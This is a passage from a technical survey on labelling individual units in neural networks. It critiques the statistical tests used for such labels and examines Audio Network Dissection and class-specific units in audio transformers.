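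The researchers tested how common this was. Two annotators looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained a unit's top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences and in only 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were real features of the top sentences. But each unit had 2.5 different patterns on average across four datasets.

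One cause is that each dataset covers only a small region of activation space, so the top sentences from two datasets can come from different places, even along the same direction. Since BERT places similar sentences close together, each dataset's top sentences will probably share a theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues also counted how often a word became steadily more or less frequent as a unit's activation rose. This happened for 27% of word–unit pairs in the novels and 23% in one set of Wikipedia passages, but for only 7.4% in both. If the two sets were unrelated, about 6% would do so by chance.

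Random directions gave patterns as often as units did, at 82%. This is limited evidence against single units, because the 768 "units" were the numbers that the layer outputs for a marker at the start of the sentence. Unlike a transformer's feed-forward units, they do not form a privileged basis. The lesson about data still applies to any label that comes from top examples in a single collection.

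### Units that respond to absence

A unit may also fire because something is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the unit's activation. A network can produce this effect with one positive and one negative weight, as in this invented example:

$$z = a_{\text{collie}} - 0.8\, a_{\text{Leonberger}}$$

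If the collie unit in the layer below outputs 5 and the Leonberger unit outputs 0, then $z$ is 5. If both output 5, $z$ is 1. The top images for $z$ would show collies and no Leonbergers, so nobody could learn from them that Leonbergers affect $z$.

To test real networks, the researchers took the 100 images that most activated each unit in the last layer before the classifier. They pasted a small patch into a random corner of each image and measured the unit's new activation. The patches came from random images, images that activated the unit most, or images that activated it least.

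| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In the two convolutional networks, the least activating patches lowered the average activation by more than two thirds, while random patches lowered it by about a tenth. The evidence is weaker for ViT-B/16, a transformer, where even the most activating patches slightly lowered the activation. These are averages over units, so they do not show how many units encode an absence. A patch that suppresses a unit also might not show anything people have a name for.

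A NOT in a compositional formula cannot replace this test. "Water AND NOT blue" describes where a unit fires in the probe data, but does not imply that blue suppresses the unit. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of the concepts that such formulas exclude, VGG19's average activation was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches on the same units. Weighted lists of concepts can also miss suppression, because many networks turn negative sums into zero, so a suppressed unit looks the same as one with nothing to respond to.

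Overlooking a model's use of absent features can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it. They discouraged the classifier from using the patch as evidence for "benign", but it still recognised only 17% of malignant lesions when a patch was present. It had apparently learned that a missing patch meant "malignant". When they also discouraged this inference, the figure rose to 43%.

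### Matches by chance

If the list of concepts is long enough, a unit that fires at random can match one of them well enough to be labeled with it. Suppose the unit fires on 50 of 1,000 photographs, and each of 1,000 unrelated concepts appears in ten. For any one concept, the chance that the unit fires on at least four of the ten photographs is about 0.09%, but the chance that this happens for at least one of the 1,000 concepts is about 60%. That concept would have an IoU of at least 4 / (50 + 10 − 4), or about 0.07, which would pass network dissection's cutoff if the same cutoff applied to whole photographs.

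Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, guard against chance matches by shuffling the data. Their network, TabPFN, makes predictions from tables, in this case records of emergency patients, and the concepts are diagnoses. Shuffling which diagnoses belong to which record breaks any real link between units and concepts. They repeat this many times, each time recording the highest score of any unit-concept pair. A real pair counts only if its score beats nearly all of these recorded scores. Fewer than 1% of the units passed, but a unit also had to be specialised in the diagnosis to pass, so the others may still carry some information about it.

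Yan and colleagues offer a guarantee instead. As their formula for the amount of probe data implies, enough independent inputs will bring every concept's measured score within $r$ of its true score, with a chosen probability. Luck can then raise the score of the chosen label $\hat{c}$ by at most $r$ and lower that of the best label $c^*$ by at most $r$. For a unit $f$, this gives

$$\mathrm{sim}(f, \hat{c}) \ge \mathrm{sim}(f, c^*) - 2r$$

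where sim is the true score. With $r = 0.05$, the chosen label is at most 0.10 worse than the best one on the list. That is useful for a score that usually lies near 1, but for network dissection a gap of 0.10 is larger than the 0.04 cutoff and many of the scores themselves. Narrowing it to 0.01 for 1,105 concepts at 95% confidence would take about 214,000 independent inputs on which the unit fires or the concept is present. The guarantee covers the worst case, so fewer inputs will often be enough. In simulations with 1,000 concepts, the error fell in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs, which means that four times as much data halved it.

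They also measure how stable a label is. They draw 100 new datasets from the probe data, each the same size as the original, by picking inputs at random and allowing repeats. They label the unit on each dataset, then collect the most frequent labels until these labels account for at least 95 of the 100 datasets. If the right concept were missing from this collection, at least 95 datasets would have produced a wrong label, which is very unlikely when the label from a single dataset is usually correct.

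This argument assumes that the right concept is on the list and that its true score exceeds all the others by a fixed margin. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but they all reuse the same inputs, so an unrepresentative probe set can bias them all in the same way. Resampling Quora questions a hundred times would not have revealed how BERT's unit 221 responds to novels.

On a ResNet-50, network dissection's labels changed less between runs than CLIP-Dissect's. CLIP-Dissect's labels were more varied and included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan and colleagues suggest that network dissection is more stable because it uses the location of the activations.

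### Tests on new inputs

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested labels for language model units in both directions. An OpenAI project had used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 units of GPT-2 XL and scored each description by how well it predicted the unit's activations. Huang and colleagues randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

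To test precision, another model was asked to list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences. To test recall, passages that activated the unit were found in a large collection of text and checked against the description. Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Descriptions taken from other units had an F1 of zero.

A unit described as responding to "days of the week" fired for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Any activation above zero counted as firing. This rule makes high recall easier but high precision harder, because it includes very weak responses to other words. Even so, the units failed to respond to about a third of the phrases that fitted their descriptions.

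The original scores were high because each used only ten passages, five that strongly activated the unit and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a unit that fires only on "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the five random passages will include it only 0.5% of the time, so the description would usually get a perfect score even though its precision is 0.5. The 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues reported for their descriptions in 2026 also came from a comparison with random text.

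*CoSy* tests a label for a unit in an image network by comparing the unit's average activation on each of 50 pictures generated from the label with its activations on ordinary photographs. The main score, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph. A useless label scores about 0.5. For output units, whose correct labels are known, the true labels averaged 0.98 to 0.99 and random ones 0.44 to 0.49.

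Kopf and colleagues, who developed the test, applied it to 50 units in the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. CLIP-Dissect averaged between 0.78 and 0.95, depending on the network. INVERT averaged between 0.73 and 0.96, but it has an advantage here because it chooses labels by their AUC on labelled photographs. MILAN averaged between 0.44 and 0.65. Some of its labels, such as "white areas" and "nothing", are very hard for an image generator to draw, so its low scores may be partly due to the test. In a ResNet-18, scores were generally lower for earlier layers. Researchers still use the test, for example in *LINE* (2026).

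A label can be too narrow and still have a high AUC. If a unit responds to all dogs, pictures of Dalmatians will activate it more than almost all ordinary photographs do, so "Dalmatian" will score close to 1. The test would reveal the error only if someone had marked the other dogs among the ordinary photographs.

### Sanity checks for the scores

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng turned this problem into a pair of tests for the scores themselves. They start with the correct labels for a concept and delete half of them at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the other test, they add wrong labels at random until the number has doubled, which imitates one that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. They required a drop on more than 90% of units, both in real networks and in simulations. These are some of the results for real networks:

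| Score | Units whose score fell after halving | Units whose score fell after doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC as used in *CoSy* | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

F1, cosine similarity and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, also passed. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* traces most of the failures to rare concepts. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, for example, a unit fires on 5% of inputs and a concept appears in 0.1%. The unit fires on 90% of the inputs with the concept, and the two agree on 95.08% of all inputs, which is the accuracy. A concept that never appeared would score 95%. Accuracy needed the fewest inputs to settle in that simulation, but its value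 barely depended on whether the concept matched the unit.

In another comparison, the researchers used units whose concept they knew, such as classifier output units, and checked whether each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is close to 0, correlation reached 0.88, IoU and F1 reached 0.81, and recall reached 0.67. IoU probably scored somewhat lower than correlation because it reduces each activation to "fires" or "does not fire". The result supports using IoU to choose between labels, but it does not support the 0.04 cutoff.

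### Plausible findings in untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects findings in which several kinds of method, including sparse autoencoders, gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a similar result from 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to predict human emotions, because the researchers had not corrected for the number of places tested.

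The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If $B$ is the number of copies and $b$ the number that score at least as well as the trained network, then

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}$$

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01. One experiment trained a simple classifier on the activations of each BERT layer to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The classifiers for every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from those for the same layer in 100 random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did better than the random copies.

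These classifiers combine all of a layer's units, with weights fitted to labelled examples, so they can match a concept in far more ways than a single unit can. The experiments therefore do not test network dissection directly. The closest evidence comes from the AlexNet layer in which 55 units passed the cutoff after nine training steps, and from the default colour labels that La Rosa and colleagues found in untrained networks.

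A label can be true of a unit in an untrained network. If random weights happen to make a unit respond to smooth, bright areas, it will also fire on sky in new photographs, so "sky" will partly predict its activations. Shuffling the concept labels tests whether a match is due to chance, while randomising the weights tests whether training produced it. A unit could pass the first test but fail the second, and its label would then be a poor guide to what the network has learned.

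### Concepts without a unit

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Timo Freiesleben argues against the idea that networks store human concepts in single units. Freiesleben's evidence is that even in ResNet, only about a quarter of the concepts in Broden match any unit, while up to 37 units match "airplane".

The missing three quarters of the concepts do not make the existing labels false, since "horse" can be right for one unit even if no unit matches "saddle". The count also depends on the method. Each unit gets only one label, so the 256 units of AlexNet's conv5 could cover at most 21% of the 1,197 concepts. ResNet's last convolutional layer has 2,048 units, more than the number of concepts, but the ceiling on IoU excludes some common concepts from any network. The list also comes from existing image collections, and a network trained on one task may not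 need to detect many of the things that people labelled in them.

Another possible reply is that the missing concepts are present in combinations of units, as Net2Vec suggests. But anyone who gives this reply concedes Freiesleben's main point, that labels for single units may each be accurate and still leave out much of what a layer represents.

The label "airplane" may be accurate for all 37 airplane units if they respond to the same airplanes. But if each unit responds to a different view or type of airplane, as the lamp units of 2014 did with lamps, the label is too broad for all of them and has low precision.

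## Audio Network Dissection: describing units that respond to sound

Network dissection relies on photographs in which someone has outlined the objects. The nearest equivalent in sound is a recording labeled with the start and end time of every event, but such recordings cover far fewer concepts than the 1,197 in the Broden image dataset. *Detect Any Sound* (2025) uses two standard collections, DESED, with 10 classes of household sound, and AudioSet Strong, with 407 classes in about 108,000 clips.

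Sound event detectors, networks that mark when each kind of sound occurs, could in principle replace the segmentation model that Bau and colleagues used in 2020. In 2024, Wu and colleagues judged that these detectors recognised too few classes because their training datasets were small. Hai, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *FlexSED* that even detectors with hundreds of classes cannot search for a sound that a user describes in words. Newer detectors can, but Schmid, Parekh and colleagues (2026) compared five of them on six tasks in *COSED* and found that none was competitive on all six.

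A sound's start and end times also carry less information than an object's outline in an image. Most pixels in a photograph show one object, because a dog in the foreground hides the wall behind it, but sounds add together. If a dog barks in heavy rain, both sounds contribute to the same cells of the spectrogram, and a unit that fires during the barks overlaps with both labels.

Labelling units by hand is harder too. People can compare fifteen photographs at a glance, but they have to play fifteen clips one at a time and remember them. The clips may also share a rhythm or timbre that the listener has no word for. Wu and colleagues therefore turn every clip into a written description and look for what the descriptions have in common.

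### From clips to a summary

Audio Network Dissection uses the 2,000 five-second clips of ESC-50 as probe data, which cover 50 classes such as church bells, clapping and glass breaking. It dissects three networks trained to name these classes. One is the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST), trained with labels. The other two are versions of BEATs, a transformer first trained by self-supervision to predict masked parts of recordings. Training on ESC-50 then adjusted every weight in the fine-tuned version but only the last layer in the frozen version, so the frozen version's hidden units did not change.

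SALMONN, a language model that also accepts sound, generates a detailed caption for every clip, averaging about five sentences. This took about 40 hours on one graphics processor, but the captions can be reused for every unit and every network. The software then runs the clips through the network and records one activation per unit and clip, so the record doesn't show when in the clip the unit responded. For each unit, it collects the captions of the five clips with the highest activations and the five with the lowest. Another language model, Llama-2-chat-13B, lists what the captions in each group have in common.

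For one AST unit, the five most activating clips were church bells, an alarm clock, a creaking wooden door and two recordings of clapping. The summary lists a bell, an alarm clock, people clapping and a croaking frog. SALMONN evidently mistook the door for a frog. The summary also describes the clips as high-quality, loud and clear, notes that three of them, including the supposed frog, gradually get louder, and suggests using them as sound effects in games or films.

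Calibration is meant to remove the points that could apply to almost any clip in the collection. The software embeds each sentence of both summaries and calculates the cosine similarity of every pair. It deletes a sentence about the most activating clips if its similarity to any sentence about the least activating ones exceeds 0.7. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a unit whose most activating clips are all "repetitive sound of a running train" with loud background noise, while its least activating clips are noisy animal sounds. The two sentences about noise have a similarity of 0.92, so the software deletes the one about the most activating clips. The other pairs score between 0.45 and 0.67, so it keeps the sentence about trains.

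Calibration can also delete a sentence that describes a real difference, because sentences with opposite meanings, such as "the clips have loud background noise" and "the clips have little background noise", may have similar embeddings. If a unit can have negative activations, the five clips with the lowest activations may produce a strong negative response rather than no response, and they may share a theme. The method uses these clips only to delete sentences, so the label leaves out that theme.

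The last step extracts single words, which Wu and colleagues call open concepts. To find adjectives, for example, the software tags each word's part of speech, drops very common words, and uses Llama to check whether each remaining adjective can describe a sound. In the train example, this filter keeps "repetitive" and removes "running". In the summary with the bell and the frog, it would presumably keep "loud" and "clear" and remove "potential" (as in "potential use in video games").

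### Matching units to a fixed list

AND can also choose a label from a fixed list, by a method that resembles CLIP-Dissect but uses captions instead of images. CLIP's text encoder turns each concept $c$ and the caption of each clip $j$ into embeddings, $\tilde{c}$ and $\tilde{d}_j$. Multiplying them gives one number per clip, and the unit receives the concept whose numbers best match its activations $u$:

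$$v_{c,j} = \tilde{c} \cdot \tilde{d}_j, \qquad \hat{c} = \arg\max_c \ \mathrm{Sim}(u, v_c)$$

Here is an invented example with three clips:

| Clip | Activation of the unit | Similarity of the caption to "dog" | Similarity of the caption to "rain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barking | 9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Whining puppy | 6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Shower of rain | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

With cosine similarity as Sim, "dog" scores 0.91 and "rain" 0.61, so the unit gets the label "dog". Unlike the summaries, this method uses all the clips.

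Wu and colleagues compared this method with two alternatives. The first, direct audio-text matching, replaces the caption's embedding with an embedding of the recording from CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP trained on sounds and text. The second gives Llama the calibrated summary and asks it to choose a concept from the list.

For the unit with the bells and the clapping, caption matching chose "bell-ringers crucifying" and audio-text matching chose "steam rushing". Both phrases come from a large, automatically collected list of sound concepts, which explains why they are odd. Neither fits the clapping. The results were better for another AST unit, whose top clips were three of breaking glass, one of water drops and one of a mouse click. Caption matching chose "glass chattering", while audio-text matching chose "ribbon being". The summary describes short, high-pitched sounds of breaking or tapping,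 which also covers the drops and the click. It also describes three of the five clips as mono, but every clip in ESC-50 is mono, so this detail only reflects which captions happened to mention it.

### Tests on output units and by ear

Wu and colleagues first tested the matching on output units, whose correct classes are known. There are 50 classes, so guessing would be right 2% of the time. They tried five versions of Sim and reported each method's best result for each network. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for all five, with caption matching first and audio-text matching second.

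| Similarity function | AST | BEATs, fine-tuned | BEATs, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 80 / 2 | 76 / 50 | 58 / 14 |
| Cosine of cubed values | 100 / 92 | 74 / 66 | 46 / 38 |
| Rank reorder | 86 / 84 | 56 / 52 | 36 / 18 |
| WPMI | 88 / 96 | 62 / 68 | 34 / 46 |
| SoftWPMI | 2 / 96 | 2 / 74 | 2 / 42 |

At its best, caption matching was right for 100%, 76% and 58% of the units, compared with 96%, 74% and 46% for audio-text matching. Llama's choices were worse, at 72%, 52% and 16%.

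The reported percentages make caption matching's lead look larger than it is. Each network has 50 output units, so one unit accounts for two percentage points, and the two methods differ by only one unit on the fine-tuned BEATs and two on AST. The best function also varies between networks and can't be identified without the correct answers. If each method used one function for all three networks, the best average would be 73% for captions and 71% for audio. SoftWPMI, the preferred function for images, does no better than guessing when combined with captions.

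Output units are also the easiest to label. Training pushes each one to respond to a single class, that class is on the list, and the probe clips come from the dataset the network was trained on. The test therefore shows that the matching works when a correct label exists, but it doesn't measure how often one exists for hidden units or evaluate the summaries.

Wu and colleagues rated the descriptions of hidden units themselves. They listened to the top clips of 120 units in middle layers and scored each description from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on the question "Does the given description accurately describe most of these audio clips?" Calibrated summaries received the highest average rating, 3.49, about halfway between neutral and mild agreement. They were also the most similar to descriptions the researchers had written.

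Ratings from people with no interest in the result would have been more convincing than the authors' own. The authors also heard only the clips that activated each unit most, so their ratings measured only recall, as do most tests of image labels.

### Removing the units for one class

Wu and colleagues also used the labels to make a network "unlearn" a sound. For each class, they ablated all the units labelled with it and measured how far the network's confidence fell on clips of that class and on clips of the others. According to their project page, confidence in related clips should fall if the labels match what the units respond to. These are the average results for AST:

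| Units removed | Fall in confidence, target class | Fall in confidence, other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the class by caption | 7.18 | 7.41 | −0.23 |
| Linked to the class by open concepts | 10.73 | 6.83 | 3.90 |
| 3,000 random units | 13.52 | 13.48 | 0.04 |

If the labels identify units that the network uses for a class, removing those units should cause a larger fall in that class than in the others, so the last column is the relevant measure. A fall in the target class alone is not enough evidence, because removing 3,000 random units, about 5% of the 55,346 dissected in AST, caused the largest fall of all.

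By this standard, caption matching failed, because removing the units it had assigned to a class harmed the other classes slightly more than it harmed that class. The same method had labelled every output unit of AST correctly, so success on output units is a poor guide to whether a method can find the hidden units a class depends on.

One likely reason is that matching has no cutoff. Network dissection leaves a unit unlabelled if its best IoU is too low, but here every unit gets the nearest of 50 classes, however weak the match. If all 55,346 units receive a label, an average class has about 1,100 of them. Most of these may have little to do with the class, and removing them would then have much the same effect as removing random units. Even removing accurately labelled units might not have an effect, since other units may compensate.

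The open concepts did better, with confidence in the target class falling 57% more than in the others. This is some evidence that these labels identify units the network uses for that class, but confidence in the other classes also fell considerably. The totals for the three rows are also hard to compare, because removing more units tends to do more damage and the methods select different numbers of units. A better control would remove the same number of random units for each class.

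The average for "other classes" may also hide larger losses of confidence for related sounds. When the researchers removed the units linked to "water drops" from the fine-tuned BEATs, confidence fell sharply for "toilet flush" and "pouring water" and less for unrelated sounds. Units that respond to water in general would produce this result, and "water drops" would then be too narrow a label for them. Or the captions for the three classes may all mention water, so the selection included separate units for each class. Removing the units as a group cannot distinguish these explanations.

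Single labels may make less sense for some of the 55,346 units than for others. The total equals 50 output units plus 4,608 in each of AST's 12 layers. Those 4,608 could be 3,072 feed-forward units plus 1,536 numbers from two later steps that apply no non-linear function. If so, a third of the hidden "units" have no privileged basis.

### Loud, high-pitched and uninterpretable units

The open concepts of 22,612 AST units (41%) include "loud". "Loud" and "high-pitched" are also common in both versions of BEATs. Wu and colleagues compared the parts of speech in the units' descriptions, following an earlier analysis of image networks with MILAN. They conclude that audio networks tell sounds apart by combining basic acoustic features rather than using high-level abstract concepts.

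The top clips of units described as "loud" had a larger average amplitude than those of other units, and the top clips of "high-pitched" units tended to have a higher median frequency, although that difference was less clear. These measurements are a useful check on the descriptions because amplitude and frequency come from the sound, not from the captions.

This does not show that the units specialise in loudness. Llama has to list something that five captions have in common, and clips of a bell, a door and some applause share little except being loud. In such cases, "loud" may be a default label, like the colour labels that La Rosa and colleagues found for weak activations in image networks. Summaries of random sets of five clips would show how often "loud" appears when no unit is involved. The result is also not directly comparable with the object detectors in the later layers of image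 networks, because their labels came from overlap with marked pixels.

To study the effect of training, Wu and colleagues counted "uninterpretable" units, whose top clips have too little in common. They used k-means to sort all of the nearly 10,000 caption sentences into 11 clusters. For example, one cluster contains many words for ringing and alarms, and another contains many words for engines and traffic. A caption belongs to a cluster if at least one of its sentences does. A unit is interpretable if at least $\tau$ of its five top captions belong to the same cluster, with $\tau$ set to 3, 4 or 5.

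The paper's pseudocode gives a different rule, which requires all the top captions to share at least $\tau$ clusters. The researchers also ran the test with 20 clips and $\tau = 20$. With 11 clusters and about five sentences per caption, no unit could realistically pass under the pseudocode's rule, so they almost certainly used $\tau$ as a number of captions.

How strict the test is depends on $\tau$, because some clusters are very large. The largest contains 891 of the 2,000 captions, or 44.6%. The chance that at least three of five random clips fall into it is

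$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.446^{k}\, 0.554^{5-k} \approx 0.40$$

With $\tau = 3$, a unit that responded at random would therefore pass at least 40% of the time, and the other clusters would raise this figure. For the largest cluster alone, the chance of passing is 13% with $\tau = 4$ and 2% with $\tau = 5$, so the stricter settings are more informative.

The share of uninterpretable units fell from the early to the later layers in AST but stayed about the same throughout the frozen BEATs. The trends were similar with 10 or 20 top clips per unit and with other values of $\tau$. They also appeared on GTZAN, a collection of music in ten genres, although the contrast was clear only at $\tau = 5$. At $\tau = 4$, no more than 20% of units there were uninterpretable. Wu and colleagues conclude that supervised training gradually narrows what units respond to, while self-supervised training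 encourages polysemantic units.

The difference in trends seems robust, but its cause is less certain because AST and BEATs differ in both design and training. AST's hidden units had been trained on the classes that make up the probe data, so its later units may group clips of the same class, whose captions naturally share words. The hidden units of the frozen BEATs had no such training. They might respond consistently to a pattern that no caption mentions, and they would then count as uninterpretable under this measure. Kawamura and colleagues found many class-specific units in another self-supervised audio model, selecting units by the entropy of their responses to known classes instead of by captions.

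### What depends on the captions

The summaries, the open concepts, the caption-based labels and the count of uninterpretable units all rely on SALMONN. Later steps cannot correctly describe a sound that SALMONN misidentifies or a property that its captions omit. In the creaking door example, the error spreads to the summary, which lists the frog as a source of sound and again as an example of rising volume.

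Later studies found the same limit with other captioning models. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT, and described the resulting directions with captions and a language model. They cut out the moments when a direction was active and joined them into two-second pieces. Captioning produced some labels that were missing from the datasets, such as "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping". But a direction that responded to the syllable "ba" was labelled "a man is speaking". The captioning model had learned mainly from music and everyday sounds, so it described little phonetic detail.

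AND captions the whole clip, so its description may concern a sound the unit did not respond to. Aparin and colleagues cut out and caption only the active moments, which avoids this problem but removes context. For a direction that responded to one vowel, the pieces consisted of many people making that vowel, which the captioning model could mistake for a conversation.

Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, changed how the top clips are chosen. They applied captions and summaries to Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, and ranked clips by the product of two numbers: the average activation over all positions, $\mu$, and the share of positions with an activation above zero, $c$:

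$$r = \mu \cdot c$$

Suppose a direction outputs 10 at one position out of a hundred and 0 elsewhere in one clip, and 0.1 at every position in another. Both clips average 0.1, but the first scores 0.001 and the second 0.1. The score favours clips in which the sound lasts, which makes captioning easier but makes the method less suitable for directions that respond to a knock or a click.

Experts listened to the top clips for 50 concepts and rated the names from 0 to 5. Names for the directions of a sparse autoencoder averaged 4.29, compared with 2.13 for names based on the model's raw activations. The same captioning procedure produced both sets of names, which suggests that the captioning model does not always cause poor labels. However, the raw activations were the running totals passed from layer to layer, which do not form a privileged basis, so the comparison doesn't show how well the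 procedure would work for feed-forward units. The researchers also named only the 5,000 most coherent autoencoder directions.

Better captioning models should help, but *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that audio models cannot yet characterise such directions as reliably as language models summarise patterns in text. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) has six models caption the same audio and checks where they agree, which reduces the dependence on any one of them. That study explains predictions rather than single units, but the same check could be added to AND, where it would catch a mistake made by one model, such as the frog, but not a gap common to all six.

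Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, used measured acoustic properties of three-second clips instead of captions. For eight of these properties, they tagged the clips with values in the highest and lowest quarters. Clips with mostly high-frequency energy are tagged "Bright", for example, and those with mostly low-frequency energy are tagged "Dark". For each unit, a search program then looked for a formula, such as "Bright AND NOT Rich", that fits the clips that activate the unit strongly and excludes those that activate it weakly.

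They tested the formulas on clips not used in the search. A unit passed if at least half of the clips that fitted its formula activated it to 60% or more of its maximum, which is a test of precision. In a classifier of music genres, 9 of the 32 units in the last hidden layer passed. On a further set of clips, 7 of those 9 had significantly higher activations when the formula applied. In a classifier of instruments, 10 of 32 units passed, and 9 of those 10 showed a significant difference.

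Each percentage in the first test is based on only ten clips, and 8 of the 19 units that passed did so with exactly five. The tags also had an unusual advantage because the two classifiers took a list of 57 acoustic measurements as input, including the eight behind the tags, rather than recordings or spectrograms. Every network therefore received a number close to "Bright" directly as input. A network like AST would have to compute brightness from the spectrogram before any of its units could respond to it.

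## Units specific to sound classes, speakers and pitch

If audio clips already have class labels, researchers can look for units that respond to particular classes without describing any sound in words. Kawamura and colleagues did this in M2D, a self-supervised audio transformer with 36,864 feed-forward units, by measuring how unevenly each unit fires across the classes.

### An entropy score for labelled sounds

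A unit fires on a clip when its activation is above zero. If $P_{k,c}$ is the share of clips in class $c$ on which unit $k$ fires, its score is

$$H_k = -\sum_c q_{k,c} \ln q_{k,c}, \qquad q_{k,c} = \frac{P_{k,c}}{\sum_{c'} P_{k,c'}}$$

Here $q$ is the unit's firing rates rescaled to add up to 1, and $H$ is their entropy. The entropy is zero if the unit fires on only one class and highest if it fires equally often on all of them.

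Suppose a unit fires on 80% of dog clips, 10% of rain clips and 10% of bell clips. Its entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.64 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The maximum for three classes is ln 3, or 1.10. A unit with rates of 8%, 1% and 1% also scores 0.64 because the rescaling removes the difference, even though it doesn't fire on 92% of the dog clips. A unit that fires on only one clip in the collection gets a perfect score of zero.

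Kawamura and colleagues therefore combine the score with two checks on how often a unit fires:

1. Discard the 5% of units that are least active.
2. Keep the 1% of units with the lowest entropy, or 2% for two collections with about 50 classes each.
3. Assign units to a class if their firing rate for that class is in the top 5%.

A "class-specific" unit can belong to several classes. For speech in six languages, M2D had an average of 199.2 such units per language, or about 1,195 assignments in all. Step 2 leaves at most 369 different units, so each must be assigned to more than three languages on average. The cutoff in step 2 is also relative, so it keeps the most uneven 1% of units even if none is very uneven.

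### Self-supervised and supervised training

The researchers ran the same analysis on a second transformer with the same design, which they trained from scratch on labelled AudioSet clips. Coverage in the table is the share of classes with at least one class-specific unit.

| Collection | Content | Units per class, self-supervised | Coverage | Units per class, supervised | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
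| ESC-50 | Everyday sounds | 37.9 | 98% | 24.7 | 94% |
| GISE-51 | Everyday sounds | 42.3 | 100% | 23.4 | 80% |
| VoxForge | Speech in six languages | 199.2 | 100% | 106.7 | 100% |
| VoxCeleb1 | Speech by gender and nationality | 28.7 | 100% | 8.4 | 49% |
| CREMA-D | Acted emotional speech | 172.0 | 100% | 98.7 | 100% |
| GTZAN | Music in ten genres | 70.2 | 100% | 48.1 | 75% |
| Surge | Synthesiser notes | 164.9 | 100% | 81.7 | 100% |
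| NSynth | Synthesiser notes | 98.5 | 100% | 49.7 | 100% |
| Average | | 101.7 | 100% | 55.2 | 87% |

Kawamura and colleagues conclude that self-supervised training produces units for a wide range of new classes, while supervised training ties units to the classes used in training. The averages of 101.7 and 55.2 are weak evidence for this. Both networks have the same number of units, so step 2 keeps equally many in each, and the gap can arise only in step 3. The supervised network's most selective units may fire less often, or each may fire for fewer classes and so be more specific.

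The difference in coverage is more informative, particularly for VoxCeleb1, where the supervised network had no units for half the classes. But that collection has only 1,500 recordings for up to 70 combinations of gender and nationality, so some firing rates are based on very few clips. The two networks may also differ in overall quality. An untrained network would have been a useful third comparison, because the most uneven 1% of its units could be selected in the same way.

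### Units shared between collections

A unit's class in one collection may not describe well what the unit responds to, so the researchers checked which classes it belonged to in other collections. They again used IoU, here the number of units two classes share divided by the number that belong to either. If two classes have 40 units each and share 10, the IoU is 10/70, or 0.14. Two random sets of 40 would share 0.04 units on average, so even a low IoU is well above chance.

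In M2D, the units for women's voices in VoxCeleb1 overlapped mainly with those for women's voices in CREMA-D, and the same was true of men's voices. The supervised network had almost no such overlap. For pitch, the researchers sorted the notes in Surge and NSynth into nine octaves. In both networks, matching octaves from the two collections shared units, especially the lowest and highest, even though the collections contain notes from different kinds of synthesiser.

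The gender units may be pitch units, because men's voices are lower on average. Testing them on recordings of high-pitched men and low-pitched women could show whether they respond to gender or pitch.

Everyday sounds matched less well. Laughter and flushing toilets had fairly high ratios between ESC-50 and GISE-51, but "train" shared more units with "wind" than with "train" in the other collection. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that recordings of trains often contain wind noise. "Cough" shared more units with "dog" than with "cough" in the other collection, perhaps because some coughs sound like barks. A unit labelled "train" from one collection might therefore really respond to a steady rush of noise, much as the image unit for white dogs turned into one for waterfalls.

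Classes within a collection also shared units. German and English had many in common, as did Spanish, French, Italian and Russian. The researchers attribute this to English and German speakers weakening unstressed vowels more than speakers of Romance languages do. Russian fits this explanation badly, because it is not a Romance language and its speakers also weaken unstressed vowels. Differences in how volunteers recorded each language could also produce these groups.

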